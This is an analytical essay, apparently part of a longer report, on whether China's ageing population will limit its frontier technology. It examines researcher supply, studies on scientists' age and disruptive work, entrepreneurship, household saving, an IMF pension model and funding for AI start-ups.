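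Chip manufacturing needs far more people. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, employs more than 80,000, many of them engineers who run and adjust its production lines around the clock. For this industry, the shrinking supply of bachelor's and master's graduates in the 2040s matters more than the number of brilliant scientists.

### Scientists who leave and return

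Migration can change the supply of top researchers much faster than births can. The United States has relied on it for decades. According to NCSES, people on temporary visas earned 61 percent of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, and 46 percent of science and engineering workers with doctorates in the United States were born abroad. About three-quarters of foreigners who earned science and engineering doctorates there were still in the country five years later, and two-thirds after ten. China attracts far fewer foreigners. International students made up about 7 percent of its doctoral enrolment in 2018.

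Returning students add little to the number of researchers in China. American universities awarded 16,773 science and engineering doctorates to temporary visa holders of all nationalities in 2024. If half of them were Chinese and all of those went home, they would add about 7 percent to the number of doctorates China awards. Returning students matter out of proportion to their number because they have worked in some of the world's best laboratories, and because each one who leaves an American laboratory is a loss to China's main rival.

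The flow of talent may be turning in China's favour, though the evidence is thin. The number of Chinese students returning from abroad to look for work reached a record in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *China's Overseas Graduates Return in Record Numbers as Job Market Shifts* (2026). These are graduates of every kind, and most go into education, consulting and internet companies, but their interest in robotics, new materials and drug manufacturing is growing quickly. In the United States, international enrolment in science and engineering fell by 9 percent between 2024 and 2025. Most of that decline came from a 24 percent drop in master's students, so it has not yet much affected the supply of doctorates.

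ITIF cites a poll by the journal *Nature* in which 75 percent of American researchers said they were considering a move abroad, after cuts to research funding and visa cancellations. The respondents were readers who chose to answer, so unhappy researchers are probably overrepresented, and many people who consider moving never do. Even a small fraction moving there could matter to China, though, if it included leaders in AI or chip design.

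### What all these researchers produce

China now publishes far more research than any other country. Its authors wrote 31 percent of the world's science and engineering articles in 2024, against 12 percent for American authors, according to NCSES. It also does very well in measures that try to allow for quality:

- **Nature Index.** This counts articles in a selected group of leading science journals. Y. Tony Yang, a professor at George Washington University, writes in Asia Times that nine of the top ten institutions in the 2025 index are Chinese, compared with one in 2016. ITIF's list of universities, ranked by the number of articles, has seven. The gap probably comes from how each list credits articles written jointly by several institutions.
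- **ASPI's tracker.** The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, looks at the most cited tenth of papers in each of 74 important technologies. Yang reports that China leads in 66 of them.
- **Highly cited articles.** NCSES instead looks at what proportion of a country's articles are among the most cited in the world. In 2022 the American proportion was higher than the Chinese one in materials science, computer science, physics, health and biology.

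The ASPI and NCSES results are compatible. China publishes about 2.6 times as many articles as the United States, so it would have as many highly cited articles even if its articles were only 39 percent as likely to be highly cited. It can lead the world in the number of excellent papers while the average American paper is better. Patents show a similar pattern. In 2024 inventors in China received the most international patents in AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum technology, but in many of these fields a larger share of American patents were among the most cited.

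Whether the total or the average matters more depends on how a field advances. If each good paper has some chance of leading to a breakthrough, the total matters more, and China is ahead. If breakthroughs come from a few laboratories with unusual freedom and ambition, a high average is a better sign. Citation counts cannot show which is true, because citations go mostly to work that many others can build on quickly. Countries with very many authors also get more citations from researchers citing colleagues at home.

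Yang doubts that China's central planning and clear targets suit fundamental discovery. Only one scientist has won a Nobel Prize for work done in China, and the Soviet Union did not keep up with the United States even when it had the world's largest scientific workforce. Neither example is decisive. Nobel committees often reward work done decades ago, when China had few well-funded laboratories, so the shortage of prizes is weak evidence about research done since 2015. Soviet scientists were also largely cut off from foreign colleagues and from companies competing for customers, whereas Chinese scientists publish in the same journals as Americans and Chinese companies sell batteries, cars and drugs around the world. But China, like the Soviet Union, has directed much of its research from the centre, which could limit its originality however many researchers it trains.

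## Whether an older workforce invents less

China's research workforce can keep growing into the 2040s, but it may produce fewer original ideas if its members are older. The largest study of this question, *Aging and the narrowing of scientific innovation*, appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans analysed the work of 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. They found that scientists overturn established ideas less often as their careers advance but get better at combining existing ones.

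### Disruption and novelty over a career

*New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study that included anyone with at least three publications and defined academic age as the number of years since a scientist's first publication. The study measured two kinds of originality. A novel paper connects areas of research that earlier papers had not. A disruptive paper replaces older work, so later researchers cite it instead of the studies it built on.

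The disruption index turns the second idea into a number:

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite only the references. If 9 later papers cite only the new paper, 3 cite both and 8 cite only its references, D is (9 − 3) ÷ 20, or 0.3. If the 9 had also cited the references, D would be (0 − 12) ÷ 20, or −0.6. A score near 1 means later papers cite the new paper almost entirely in place of its sources.

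The team followed 64,385 scientists who had published for at least 40 years to see how disruption changes over a career. Early in their careers, about a quarter of them produced papers that ranked among the most disruptive tenth. The probability of producing such a paper fell sharply with academic age in every field. But novelty rose with age, which Wu attributes to older people knowing more things to combine.

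Scientists also hold on to the literature they learned from. The papers they cite get about one month older for each year of their career, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service. The paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before the scientist's own first publication. Researchers who compared early drafts with the published versions also found that older reviewers push younger authors to cite older work.

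*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the research, also looked at whole fields. Fields with a larger share of scientists who had published for 20 years or more took up new topics more slowly. The ageing usually came before the slowdown, which suggests ageing was a cause, but Cui, Wu and Evans say they cannot prove this. Scientists who moved to a new institution, changed topic or worked with younger colleagues cited newer papers than those who did not.

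### Does the index measure originality?

Critics doubt that citation patterns can show whether a paper changed its field. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out that a paper can score 0.33 without being a breakthrough. This happens when the calculation includes only three later papers, two of which cite the paper but not its references, while the third cites both. They also argue that younger researchers may simply have different citing habits.

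*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) tested the ageing result on 12.9 million papers using four measures of influence, including disruption. It concludes that the disruption index may be a poor measure of the ability to write papers that start a new line of research. But all four measures fell with academic age, so the decline does not depend entirely on the disputed index.

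Another possibility is that the most disruptive people leave universities early, as the biomedical engineer Park Jonghwa suggests in Asia Business Daily's *Why Do Older Scientists Become More Conservative?*. This cannot explain the decline among the 64,385 long-serving scientists, because that group contained the same people throughout. The group is limited as evidence about China, however, because few of its members can have trained there. They began publishing by about 1980, before China had awarded its first doctorates.

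A disruptive paper may also soon be forgotten. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, therefore looked for papers in both the top 5 percent for disrupting the work they cite and the bottom 5 percent for being disrupted by later work. Among 206,130 scientists with careers of more than 40 years, the chance that a paper met both criteria rose from about 1 percent at the start of a career to 2.2 percent by year 40.

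Reputation may explain part of that increase. Among equally disruptive papers, those by senior scientists got more citations and grants, which would help them last. Balazs Aczel, quoted in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (王, 2026), adds that a young scientist with a bold idea may invite a senior colleague to be a co-author, so the names on a paper do not show whose idea it was.

The increase does not hold in computer science and mathematics, where a researcher's chance of writing a lasting disruptive paper falls over a career. Deng and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs in these fields depend more on individual insight and less on experience and resources. Computer scientists also cite newer work than researchers in any other field, about seven years old on average, compared with thirteen in mathematics. If age matters in any frontier technology, it is most likely to matter in AI. In medicine, biology,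 physics and chemistry, experience seems to matter more.

Scientists also differ widely in how quickly they enter new fields. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured this with the relation F ~ N^β, where F is the number of fields a scientist has worked in, N is the number of papers and β (beta) varies by scientist. Herbert Simon, who worked in economics, psychology and computer science, had a β of 0.72, while a specialist physicist in the study had 0.23. A scientist who starts in one field would have worked in about 27 fields after 100 papers with Simon's β, and about 3 with the physicist's.

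Both generalists and specialists produced less disruptive work as they aged, but late-career generalists were about as disruptive as early-career specialists. Generalists published fewer papers, though, and have become rarer in every discipline in the study. A system that rewards the number of papers will tend to drive them out, whatever the age of its scientists.

### Comparing countries

The *Science* paper found that countries with younger scientists, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work than countries with older ones, such as the United States and Japan. Evans worries that an ageing American workforce is concentrating on old ideas, and Wu recommends bringing in young scientists from abroad. On this evidence, China has so far gained from having young researchers and will lose some of that advantage as they age.

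The full data make that reading much weaker. Larrègue and Gingras plotted the countries that the original figure left unlabelled. In 2010 the average academic age was almost the same in Iraq (5.2 years), China (5.4) and Nigeria (5.5). Yet 57.5 percent of Iraqi papers and 56 percent of Nigerian ones had a positive disruption score, compared with 26.9 percent of Chinese papers, which placed China 66th. Something other than age must account for a gap of about 30 percentage points.

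Local citing is one possible reason that countries with younger scientists score higher on disruption. Researchers in a country may begin to cite a national paper in place of the foreign work it draws on, which raises the paper's disruption score even if it contains nothing new. In *The Geography of Science*, Nagaraj and Yao (2026) found that citations of Chinese research tend to come from China, even for work in the top journals. Countries with young scientists also tend to have fast-growing universities and new laboratories, which could affect their research regardless of the scientists' ages. Comparisons between countries cannot separate these causes from the effect of age.

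A better test is a sudden change in one country's rules, such as the one in 1994, when American universities lost the power to make professors retire at 70. The *Science* team compared the papers that American and British scientists cited before and after, and concluded that the change had caused Americans to cite older work. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, and amounted to about 0.3 years. In a longer series from another database, the average age of references from 1995 to 2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. Compulsory retirement in France, Germany and Switzerland has not made their research more disruptive than America's either. The effect of age on individual scientists is therefore much better established than its effect on nations.

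### When scientists and inventors do their best work

Older research on age mostly used prizes, citations or numbers of papers. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Charles Jones of the growth model), and Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University studied 525 Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine from 1900 to 2008. Scientific American reports that winners in all three fields did their greatest work at increasingly late ages. The main exception was quantum mechanics in the 1920s and 1930s, probably because the field was so new that young physicists had little earlier work to master.

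Benjamin Jones attributes the later peak in inventiveness to the burden of knowledge. Each generation has to learn what previous ones discovered before it can add anything, so training takes longer. A later peak reduces the harm from an ageing workforce, because more workers are still approaching their best years, but longer training also leaves each person fewer productive years. Artificial intelligence may resemble early quantum mechanics, because many of its important methods are recent and a student can reach the frontier quickly.

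A later study of 5.6 million biomedical articles from 1980 to 2009, co-written by Weinberg, suggests that the typical scientist peaks early after all. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* (2022) reports that other researchers cited an average scientist's late articles one-half to two-thirds less often than the early ones. Earlier studies had missed this decline because the least innovative scientists tended to stop publishing when young. Those who kept publishing were better than average to begin with, so older scientists as a group looked as good as younger ones.

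As scientists age, the number of papers they write falls less than the impact of each paper. In *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008) studied 13,680 professors in Quebec. The number of papers they wrote rose sharply between the ages of 28 and 40 and more slowly until 50, then held steady among the most active until retirement. Professors over 55 still wrote high-impact papers. In *Why Has Science Become an Old Man’s Game?*, Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023) found that productivity in American chemistry departments dropped markedly only after 60. If the average age of a profession rose from 38 to 41, most of its members would still be well under 60.

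### Older bosses and fewer start-ups

Ageing could also reduce the number of new companies, which often bring new technology to market. Liang, Wang and Lazear (2014), in *Demographics and Entrepreneurship*, argue that founding a company takes creativity, which falls with age, and business skill. People acquire business skill in senior posts, where they make decisions and see how a firm works. In an ageing country older workers already fill those posts, so younger workers wait longer to acquire that skill.

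Their model represents this with a worker's rank, the share of the workforce that is younger. The chance of starting a business rises with rank, because rank brings skill, and falls with age, because creativity declines. The paper's formula and estimates imply that a 35-year-old is older than about 58 percent of the workforce in Uganda but only about 31 percent in Japan.

Liang and colleagues tested the model with Global Entrepreneurship Monitor survey data on about 1.3 million people in 82 countries from 2001 to 2010. They measured the share of people who owned and managed a business that paid wages and was no more than 42 months old. A decrease of one standard deviation in a country's median age was associated with an increase of 2.5 percentage points in this share, equal to about 40 percent of the average.

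People of the same age were less likely to start a business in a country with an older population, and the difference was greatest between ages 30 and 40. If older countries had fewer new businesses only because they had fewer creative young people, 35-year-olds would be equally likely to start one everywhere. The pattern better fits the idea that older workers block younger ones' promotion. Japan's history fits this idea too. The share of its managers who were under 35 fell from 32 percent in 1976 to 16 percent in 1994, and the country has produced few large new technology companies since, despite spending heavily on research.

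The usual objection is that successful founders tend to be middle-aged. A study of US Census records by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones and others found that the founders of the fastest-growing new companies were 45 on average. This counts against the importance of youthful creativity, but it supports the model's emphasis on experience, since a founder of 45 has had twenty years to learn. Liang and colleagues themselves found that the chance of starting a business rises at least until the thirties.

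A more serious weakness is that most new businesses have nothing to do with frontier technology. The standard survey question counts a new restaurant with one waiter the same as a new chip design company. The study also compares countries and has the same problem as the disruption rankings, although Liang and colleagues controlled for income, education, start-up costs and property rights. Liang co-founded the Chinese travel company Trip.com and campaigns prominently for more births, so the conclusion supports his cause, though the data are public and others can check them.

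The model's result for China is less obvious than its general message suggests. The next table shows the estimated rank of a Chinese 35-year-old, based on the 2020 census and official birth figures and assuming births stay at their 2025 level.

| Year | Share of people aged 20–64 who are under 35 |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 27% |
| 2035 | 30% |
| 2046 | 28% |
| 2055 | 21% |

China is already slightly below the Japanese figure in the model. Its young workers should move up a little by 2035, as the huge cohorts born in the 1960s retire and the fairly large ones born in the 2010s start work. Promotion would become much harder only around 2050, when the young workers will be those born after 2020.

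The model also assumes that every firm has the same age structure as the country. But a firm in a new industry, such as a robot company founded last year, has no older generation of managers, and Chinese technology firms have often pushed out staff over 35. Blocked promotion is therefore more likely in state-owned companies, hospitals and universities than in AI start-ups.

### How old China's researchers will be

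Much of the debate depends on how fast Chinese researchers will age, but nobody seems to have published a forecast. The rough estimate below is based on the number of doctorates awarded each year. It assumes that people earn a doctorate at 28, that they retire at about 60 in 2025 and 63 from 2040, and that births stay at their 2025 level. Researchers count as junior for the first 20 years after their doctorate.

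| Year | Average age of doctorate holders, 2025 entry rate | Average age, yearly doctorates stay at 2025 number | Juniors per senior, 2025 entry rate | Average age of everyone aged 20–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 38 | 38 | 8 | 44 |
| 2046 | 41 | 43 | 3.5 | 45 |
| 2060 | 47 | 45 | 1 | 46 |

Doctorate holders stay younger than the rest of the workforce through 2046 because each year's new graduates far outnumber the doctorate holders who retire. Their average age rises by about three years, or about five if the number of new doctorates stops growing. If the papers researchers cite get a month older with each year of their careers, three more years would make those papers about three months older. That effect is small compared with the effects of funding or freedom to choose a topic.

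China now has about eight junior doctorate holders for each senior one, and by 2046 it would have three or four, a larger shift than the change in average age. Senior scientists review papers, judge grants and run laboratories, so having more of them could slow the arrival of new topics even while the average researcher is only 41. Cui and colleagues' findings on whole fields point in this direction, but they are not enough to estimate the size of the effect.

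These figures count everyone with a doctorate, including those who leave research, and omit older scientists who never earned one, so the true average for 2025 is probably a little higher. They also omit engineers with a bachelor's or master's degree, whose average age will rise sooner because the fall in births reaches them first.

The same sequence happened among American chemistry faculty, whose average age rose from 39 in 1960 to 53 in 2010, according to Fons-Rosen and colleagues. In the 1960s universities hired three people for each one who left, which kept the profession young. When hiring slowed, the large group hired in those years aged in its posts. Changes in hiring explain about half of the ageing, and adding later retirement raises that to close to 80 percent. Longer training, the "burden of knowledge", explains only about a quarter (these shares overlap somewhat). China's boom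 in doctorates is larger and its cohorts will shrink faster, so the average age of its researchers could rise by about six years between 2046 and 2060.

### Retirement and longer careers

China's retirement reform will keep scientists at work longer, but few will be old enough for this to matter much before 2046. Even if every doctorate holder worked until 70, their average age in 2046 would be about 42 instead of 41, because those affected earned their doctorates before 2012, when China awarded about 50,000 a year or fewer. Women in office jobs will gain three working years in their late fifties, an age at which the Quebec professors were still writing influential papers.

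Longer careers could do more harm by keeping old scientists in their posts than through the research those scientists do. Cui and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 500 star life scientists who died early. After the deaths, their subfields became more innovative than those of comparable stars who survived, apparently because outsiders moved in. Retirement may have a weaker effect than death, since a retired professor can keep an office, advise a ministry and recommend former students for jobs.

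China can change the age of its research workforce far more through hiring than through retirement rules. Giving permanent posts to its surplus of doctorate holders now would keep the workforce young through the 2030s, when competition in frontier technology may be most intense. They would then fill the senior posts in the 2050s, when the few young scientists born after 2020 are looking for jobs.

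## Whether ageing will make capital scarce

Chinese households will probably save less of their income as more of them retire. But the country's need for new investment will fall too, so China could save much less without running short of capital. The narrower problem is that AI laboratories and chip designers need investors who can afford to lose their money, and most Chinese households keep their savings in banks.

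### Saving over a lifetime

The standard theory of saving is the life-cycle hypothesis, which Franco Modigliani and Richard Brumberg proposed in 1954. It holds that people save while they work and spend their savings after they retire, to keep about the same standard of living throughout their lives. A country's saving rate then depends on how many workers it has for each retired person.

Suppose everyone works for 40 years, earns 100 a year and then lives for 20 years in retirement, with no pension, interest or pay rises. If they spread their lifetime income of 4,000 evenly over the 60 years, they can spend about 67 a year. Each worker therefore saves about 33 a year, and each retired person withdraws about 67.

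| Workers for each retired person | Their income | Their saving | Spent by the retired person | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 100 | 67 | 11% |
| 2.4 | 240 | 80 | 67 | 6% |
| 2 | 200 | 67 | 67 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 120 | 40 | 67 | −22% |

China had about 2.4 people aged 20 to 59 for each person aged 60 or over in 2025, and may have only about 1.2 by 2050. The example exaggerates the likely fall in saving, because pensions pay for part of retirement and most retired people spend their savings slowly. It also puts China's current saving rate far too low. Fast growth explains some of the difference, because when pay rises quickly, workers save from much larger incomes than retired people ever had, and their saving outweighs what retired people spend. The demographic dividend's effect on saving explains some of the rest.

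### What China saves now

The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Households' Income and Consumption Expenditure in 2025* gives average income and spending from a survey of 160,000 households. The difference between the two is saving.

| Yuan per person, 2025 | Disposable income | Consumption | Saving | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 43,377 | 29,476 | 13,901 | 32% |
| Cities | 56,502 | 35,869 | 20,633 | 37% |
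| Countryside | 24,456 | 20,259 | 4,197 | 17% |

National saving also includes what companies and the government save. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), its regular review of the economy, estimates national saving at 42.1 percent of GDP in 2025, or about 59 trillion yuan. China invested 38.8 percent of GDP at home, and the remaining 3.3 percent went abroad. The IMF expects national saving to still be 41.3 percent of GDP in 2030. Household saving in the survey is about a third of the national total, but the true share is probably higher because surveys tend to miss the richest households.

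Chinese households added 9.39 trillion yuan to their bank deposits in the first nine months of 2026, out of 20.76 trillion yuan in new deposits overall, according to *央行：前三季度人民币存款增加20.76万亿元* (2026), a report of central bank data in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. New loans came to only 11.52 trillion yuan. Deposits also grow when banks buy government bonds, so the gap is not a pure measure of unused savings, but it gives no sign of a shortage. According to the central bank's monetary policy report for the third quarter, households held about half of all deposits at the end of September, which works out at roughly 125,000 yuan per person.

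The yield on ten-year government bonds fell from 3.1 percent in 2021 to 1.8 percent in 2025, which also suggests that capital is plentiful. But prices across the economy fell by about 1 percent in 2025, so a company that borrowed at 1.8 percent paid nearly 3 percent in real terms.

### The IMF's model of an ageing China

In a pension study published in February 2026, the IMF economists Bonthuis and colleagues estimate how ageing will change saving, output and interest rates up to 2050. They use an overlapping-generations model, which includes people of many ages, some working and saving while others are retired.

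The model has 80 age groups, from 20 to 99, in the cities and in the countryside. People choose how much to work, spend and save over their lives. City workers pay about 8 percent of their wages into the pension system and later receive 44 percent of the average urban wage. Rural workers earn 40 percent as much as city workers, pay no contributions and receive a small fixed pension, so they have more reason to save for old age.

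Firms combine capital and labour according to this formula:

Y = A × K^0.5 × L^0.5

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour adjusted for skill, and A is productivity, which grows by 4 percent a year. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, while doubling only one of them raises it by 41 percent. A tenth of the capital wears out each year.

All household savings go into firms' capital or government bonds. The interest rate adjusts until households want to hold as much as firms and the government want to use. Government debt rises from 110 to 150 percent of GDP within ten years, then stays there, and a consumption tax changes every year to balance the budget.

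Bonthuis and colleagues started their simulation in 1950 to reproduce the bulges in China's population, and followed United Nations forecasts from 2024. The population aged 20 to 59 falls by 26 percent by 2050. They report that the old-age dependency ratio, defined as the number of people aged 60 and over per 100 aged 20 to 59, rises from 25.4 to 45.2. That cannot be right, because the ratio by that definition was already about 41 in 2025. The figures fit better as the percentage of adults who are 60 or over. If so, the model has about 82 older people per 100 of working age in 2050, or 1.2 people of working age for each older person.

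| Result | 2024 | 2050, without the retirement reform | 2050, with the retirement reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household saving, share of income | 28% | 14% | about 15% |
| Pension spending, share of GDP | 5.4% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| GDP compared with its trend | – | 18% lower | about 13% lower |
| Interest rate compared with 2024 | – | about 1 point lower | about 0.9 points lower |

Interest rates fall in the IMF model because the demand for savings falls slightly more than the supply. Firms want to invest less when the workforce shrinks, since slower growth requires less new capital. Suppose a country needs capital worth three times its yearly output. If output grows by 4 percent a year, it must add new capital worth 12 percent of GDP every year, besides replacing what wears out. If output grows by 2 percent, it must add only 6 percent.

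Retiring later raises saving overall, although individuals have shorter retirements to save for, because more of the population is still working and workers save more than retired people. Bonthuis and colleagues also tested several other policies on top of the legislated reform:

| Policy | GDP in 2050 | Pension spending, points of GDP | Saving rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double rural pensions | 0.5% lower | 0.6 higher | 0.3 points lower |
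| Cut urban pensions as people live longer | 1.9% higher | 1.3 lower | 0.7 points higher |
| Raise the retirement age to 65 for everyone | 3.1% higher | 1.8 lower | slightly higher |
| Move half of new rural workers to the cities | about 6% higher | 0.7 lower | not reported |

Doubling rural pensions has little effect on national saving, but it lowers the rural saving rate by 3.4 percentage points. Moving young people to the cities saves money only until they retire about 40 years later and draw the larger urban pension.

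### The 18 percent and the 2 points

The 18 percent loss that the model predicts for 2050 is relative to a path on which output per person grows as fast as productivity, not to the size of China's economy today. Bonthuis and colleagues removed population and productivity growth from the GDP figures, according to a note to the paper's charts. On the comparison path, output per person would be 2.8 times its 2024 level by 2050. With ageing, it would be about 2.3 times its 2024 level, growing by a little over 3 percent a year on average.

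The paper's other headline figure, a loss of about 2 percentage points of yearly growth, is harder to interpret. Losing 2 points every year for 26 years would make GDP 41 percent lower, but a loss of 18 percent equals only about 0.8 points a year. The 2 points are most likely the fall in the growth rate between 2024 and 2050, from about 4.2 percent to about 2.2 percent, with small losses in the 2020s and large ones in the 2040s. The paper does not state this outright. The 0.2 points it credits to the retirement reform is a yearly average, so it is not strictly comparable with the 2 points.

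### Testing the assumptions

Some of the model's assumptions make capital look scarcer than it would be, and others make it look more plentiful.

In the model, China neither lends nor borrows abroad. In reality, it sent about 4.6 trillion yuan abroad in 2025 and held $3.7 trillion in official reserves. If saving fell short of investment, China could lend less abroad or sell some of its foreign assets before it had to borrow.

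**Steady productivity growth.** Taken literally, the assumption that A grows by 4 percent a year implies that output per worker would eventually grow by about 8 percent a year, because capital would grow too. But Bonthuis and colleagues chose the rate to match China's potential growth of 4.2 percent in 2024, so it seems to represent growth in output per worker. Holding it constant until 2050 is optimistic. Slower productivity growth would leave people poorer than they would otherwise be, but firms would also need less capital. Capital is more likely to become scarce if growth speeds up. If AI raised growth from 2 to 5 percent a year, the country in the earlier example would have to add new capital worth 15 percent of GDP each year instead of 6, at a time when many savers had retired.

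The model has no separate term for education. Apart from the general 4 percent trend, a worker's productivity depends only on age and place. If better schooling made the average worker of 2050 another 10 percent more productive, the effective workforce would shrink by about 19 percent rather than 26 percent. The trend probably already includes some of this gain, since past workers were also becoming better educated.

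People in the model leave nothing to their children. They are also, in effect, fully insured against outliving their savings, so nobody holds money back in case they live to 95. Bonthuis and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out bequests may exaggerate the fall in saving.

**Higher taxes instead of more debt.** Pension spending rises by nearly 10 points of GDP, and most of the money has to come from the consumption tax. Household spending is less than half of GDP, so without the retirement reform the tax rate would have to rise by more than 20 points. A government unwilling to raise the tax that much would borrow more, and its bonds would compete with companies for savings. The IMF review, which uses a similarly broad definition of debt, already projects that government debt will reach 163 percent of GDP in 2034.

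The model also has rural households saving a larger share of their income today than urban ones, at 38 percent against 25, while the official survey shows the reverse, at 17 percent against 37. Bonthuis and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out some reasons urban households save, such as buying a home, paying for children's education or preparing for illness. Ageing may affect these motives quite differently.

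### Other reasons for high saving

Weak public services are one of the main alternative explanations for China's high household saving. *Reforms to Reduce China's High Household Savings* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares around 240 Chinese prefectures from 2012 to 2022. A 10 percent increase in government health spending was associated with a fall of 0.8 percentage points in the rural saving rate over the following years, and the same increase in social security spending with a fall of 0.5 points. The effect on urban households was small. China spends about 3.5 percent of GDP on public health care, compared with an average of 7.2 percent in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. If this explanation is right, an ageing population could keep saving heavily while public services remain weak, and saving would fall faster if Beijing spent more on them.

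Residence rules also raise saving. More than 200 million people live in cities without an urban *hukou*, or household registration. According to Xu and colleagues, their households save a share of income 6.8 percentage points higher than similar households with one. On this account, saving depends on how quickly large cities open their benefits to migrants, regardless of the population's age. The IMF estimates that giving urban status to 100 million migrants would raise consumption by about 1 percent of GDP, and that combining such reforms with more social spending could raise it by up to 3 percent. Even then, China would save far more than most countries.

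Housing affects saving in two ways. Young people who want a flat save for the deposit, while owners whose flats rise in value feel richer and save less. Xu and colleagues found that the first effect has weakened since the property market began to fall in 2021, apparently because many people have put off buying. The second effect remains, so falling prices have pushed owners to save more. Saving should therefore ease once prices stop falling. In the longer run, fewer young people will need to save for a first home, but people who inherit their parents' flats may not feel much richer if there are too few buyers.

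In 2011 the economists Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang suggested that parents of sons save to improve their sons' chances of marrying, because China has too few young women. By their estimate, this could explain about half of the rise in household saving between 1990 and 2007. The imbalance was worst among children born in the mid-2000s, at about 120 boys for every 100 girls, and has eased since. Most men born then will reach marrying age around 2030, so their parents' reason to save should fade during the 2030s, while large numbers of older workers retire.

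Some recent saving comes from worry or a lack of things to buy. In a survey at the end of 2024, 61.4 percent of people preferred saving to spending or investing, according to Sixth Tone's *Behind China's Growth Numbers, a Nation Still Saving*. The share has been above half since 2020. Yet many younger workers may be saving too little for old age. *Why China's Workers Aren't Saving Enough for Retirement* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) reports that Chinese pensions replace about 50 percent of earlier pay, below the usual recommendation of at least 70 percent. If workers respond by saving more, they will delay the fall in saving that life-cycle theory predicts.

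### Japan's experience

Japan has already been through much of this. *Household Saving in Japan* (Horioka, 2024) reports that Japanese households saved 23.2 percent of their income at the peak in the mid-1970s and 1.1 percent in 2024. They spent more than they earned from 2013 to 2015 and again in 2023. These rates come from the national accounts and subtract the wear on houses and other property, so they are not comparable with China's 32 percent. Japan's household survey shows salaried workers saving 37.8 percent in 2024.

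Horioka's two papers seem to disagree about how much of the fall in household saving is due to ageing. The one on household saving cites work by Takashi Unayama and others on the fall between 1999 and 2014. They found that only 13 percent of it came from the growing weight of old people in the economy, while 86 percent came from old people saving less than old people used to, as their pensions and investment income shrank. In *The Impact of Population Aging on the Household Saving Rate*, however, Horioka (2026) finds that ageing largely explains the trend since the mid-1970s and expects the rate to fall below zero.

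The two findings can be reconciled. Japan cut pensions partly because it had more old people to support, and the cuts led them to spend more of their savings. Ageing may therefore have reduced saving more through the pension system than by changing the mix of savers. China's urban pensions are generous compared with its rural ones, and cutting them in the 2030s could have the same effect as in Japan. In the IMF model, by contrast, workers who expect smaller pensions save more. Both could happen, with retirees saving less and workers saving more.

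Japanese people also spend their savings much more slowly than the life-cycle theory suggests. From 2003 to 2024, retired couples ran down their financial wealth by about 1 to 3 percent in most years. At the 2024 rate of 1.6 percent, their wealth would last 63 years. Horioka attributes this to people wanting to leave something to their children and fearing a long life or large medical bills. If China's old people behave the same way, saving will fall less than the IMF model predicts.

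Japan did not run short of capital. Its companies saved a great deal, and interest rates stayed close to zero for most of the years after the late 1990s. Horioka expects no serious shortage in future either, because a smaller population needs less new investment and Japan can borrow abroad.

### Enough money for frontier technology

Frontier technology needs little money compared with China's total saving. An advanced chip plant costs about $20 billion, or 140 billion yuan, roughly a quarter of one percent of what China invests in a year. The largest American cloud companies spent around $400 billion in 2025, much of it on AI data centres. Matching that would take about 2.8 trillion yuan, or 2 percent of China's GDP. Investment in China has already fallen by almost 4 percent of GDP since 2021 as building has slowed, which has freed up more than enough money to do so.

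Even if household saving fell as sharply as in the IMF model, China would still save a lot. Household income in the official survey equals about 43 percent of GDP, so a 14-point fall in the household saving rate would lower national saving by about 6 points, to 36 percent of GDP. The true loss could be somewhat larger, because the survey misses some income. The United States saves less than 20 percent of its GDP and leads the world in AI, helped by foreign investors and by financial markets that put large sums into risky companies.

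China's largest technology companies can pay for much of their AI work out of profits. In 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan over three years on computing and AI. The hedge fund that owns DeepSeek funded its growth. These companies' budgets depend on sales and access to chips, not on pensioners' savings.

China is much weaker at providing the outside investment that new companies need. Private investors put $9.3 billion into Chinese AI companies in 2024 and $109.1 billion into American ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index, though the figures leave out much of what the Chinese government spends. Since January 2025, US rules have also limited American investment in Chinese firms working on advanced chips, quantum computing and some kinds of AI.

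Bank loans are a poor substitute for shares in a risky company. Suppose ten start-ups each raise 10 million yuan, and nine fail while the tenth becomes worth twenty times as much. Banks that lent the money at 5 percent would get back 10.5 million yuan, while investors who bought shares would get 200 million. Banks therefore prefer borrowers with assets they can seize if the business fails, such as land or machines. A chip factory can offer such assets, but a laboratory whose main asset is its researchers cannot.

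Chinese households are slowly moving towards riskier assets. Deposits held by non-bank financial firms, which grow when people buy shares and investment products, rose by 19.1 percent in the year to September 2026. But three-quarters of household deposits are in fixed-term accounts, up from about 65 percent at the end of 2020, and old people living on their savings have good reason to avoid large risks. Ageing could therefore reduce the money available for start-ups even if total saving stays high.

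### State funds and who takes the losses

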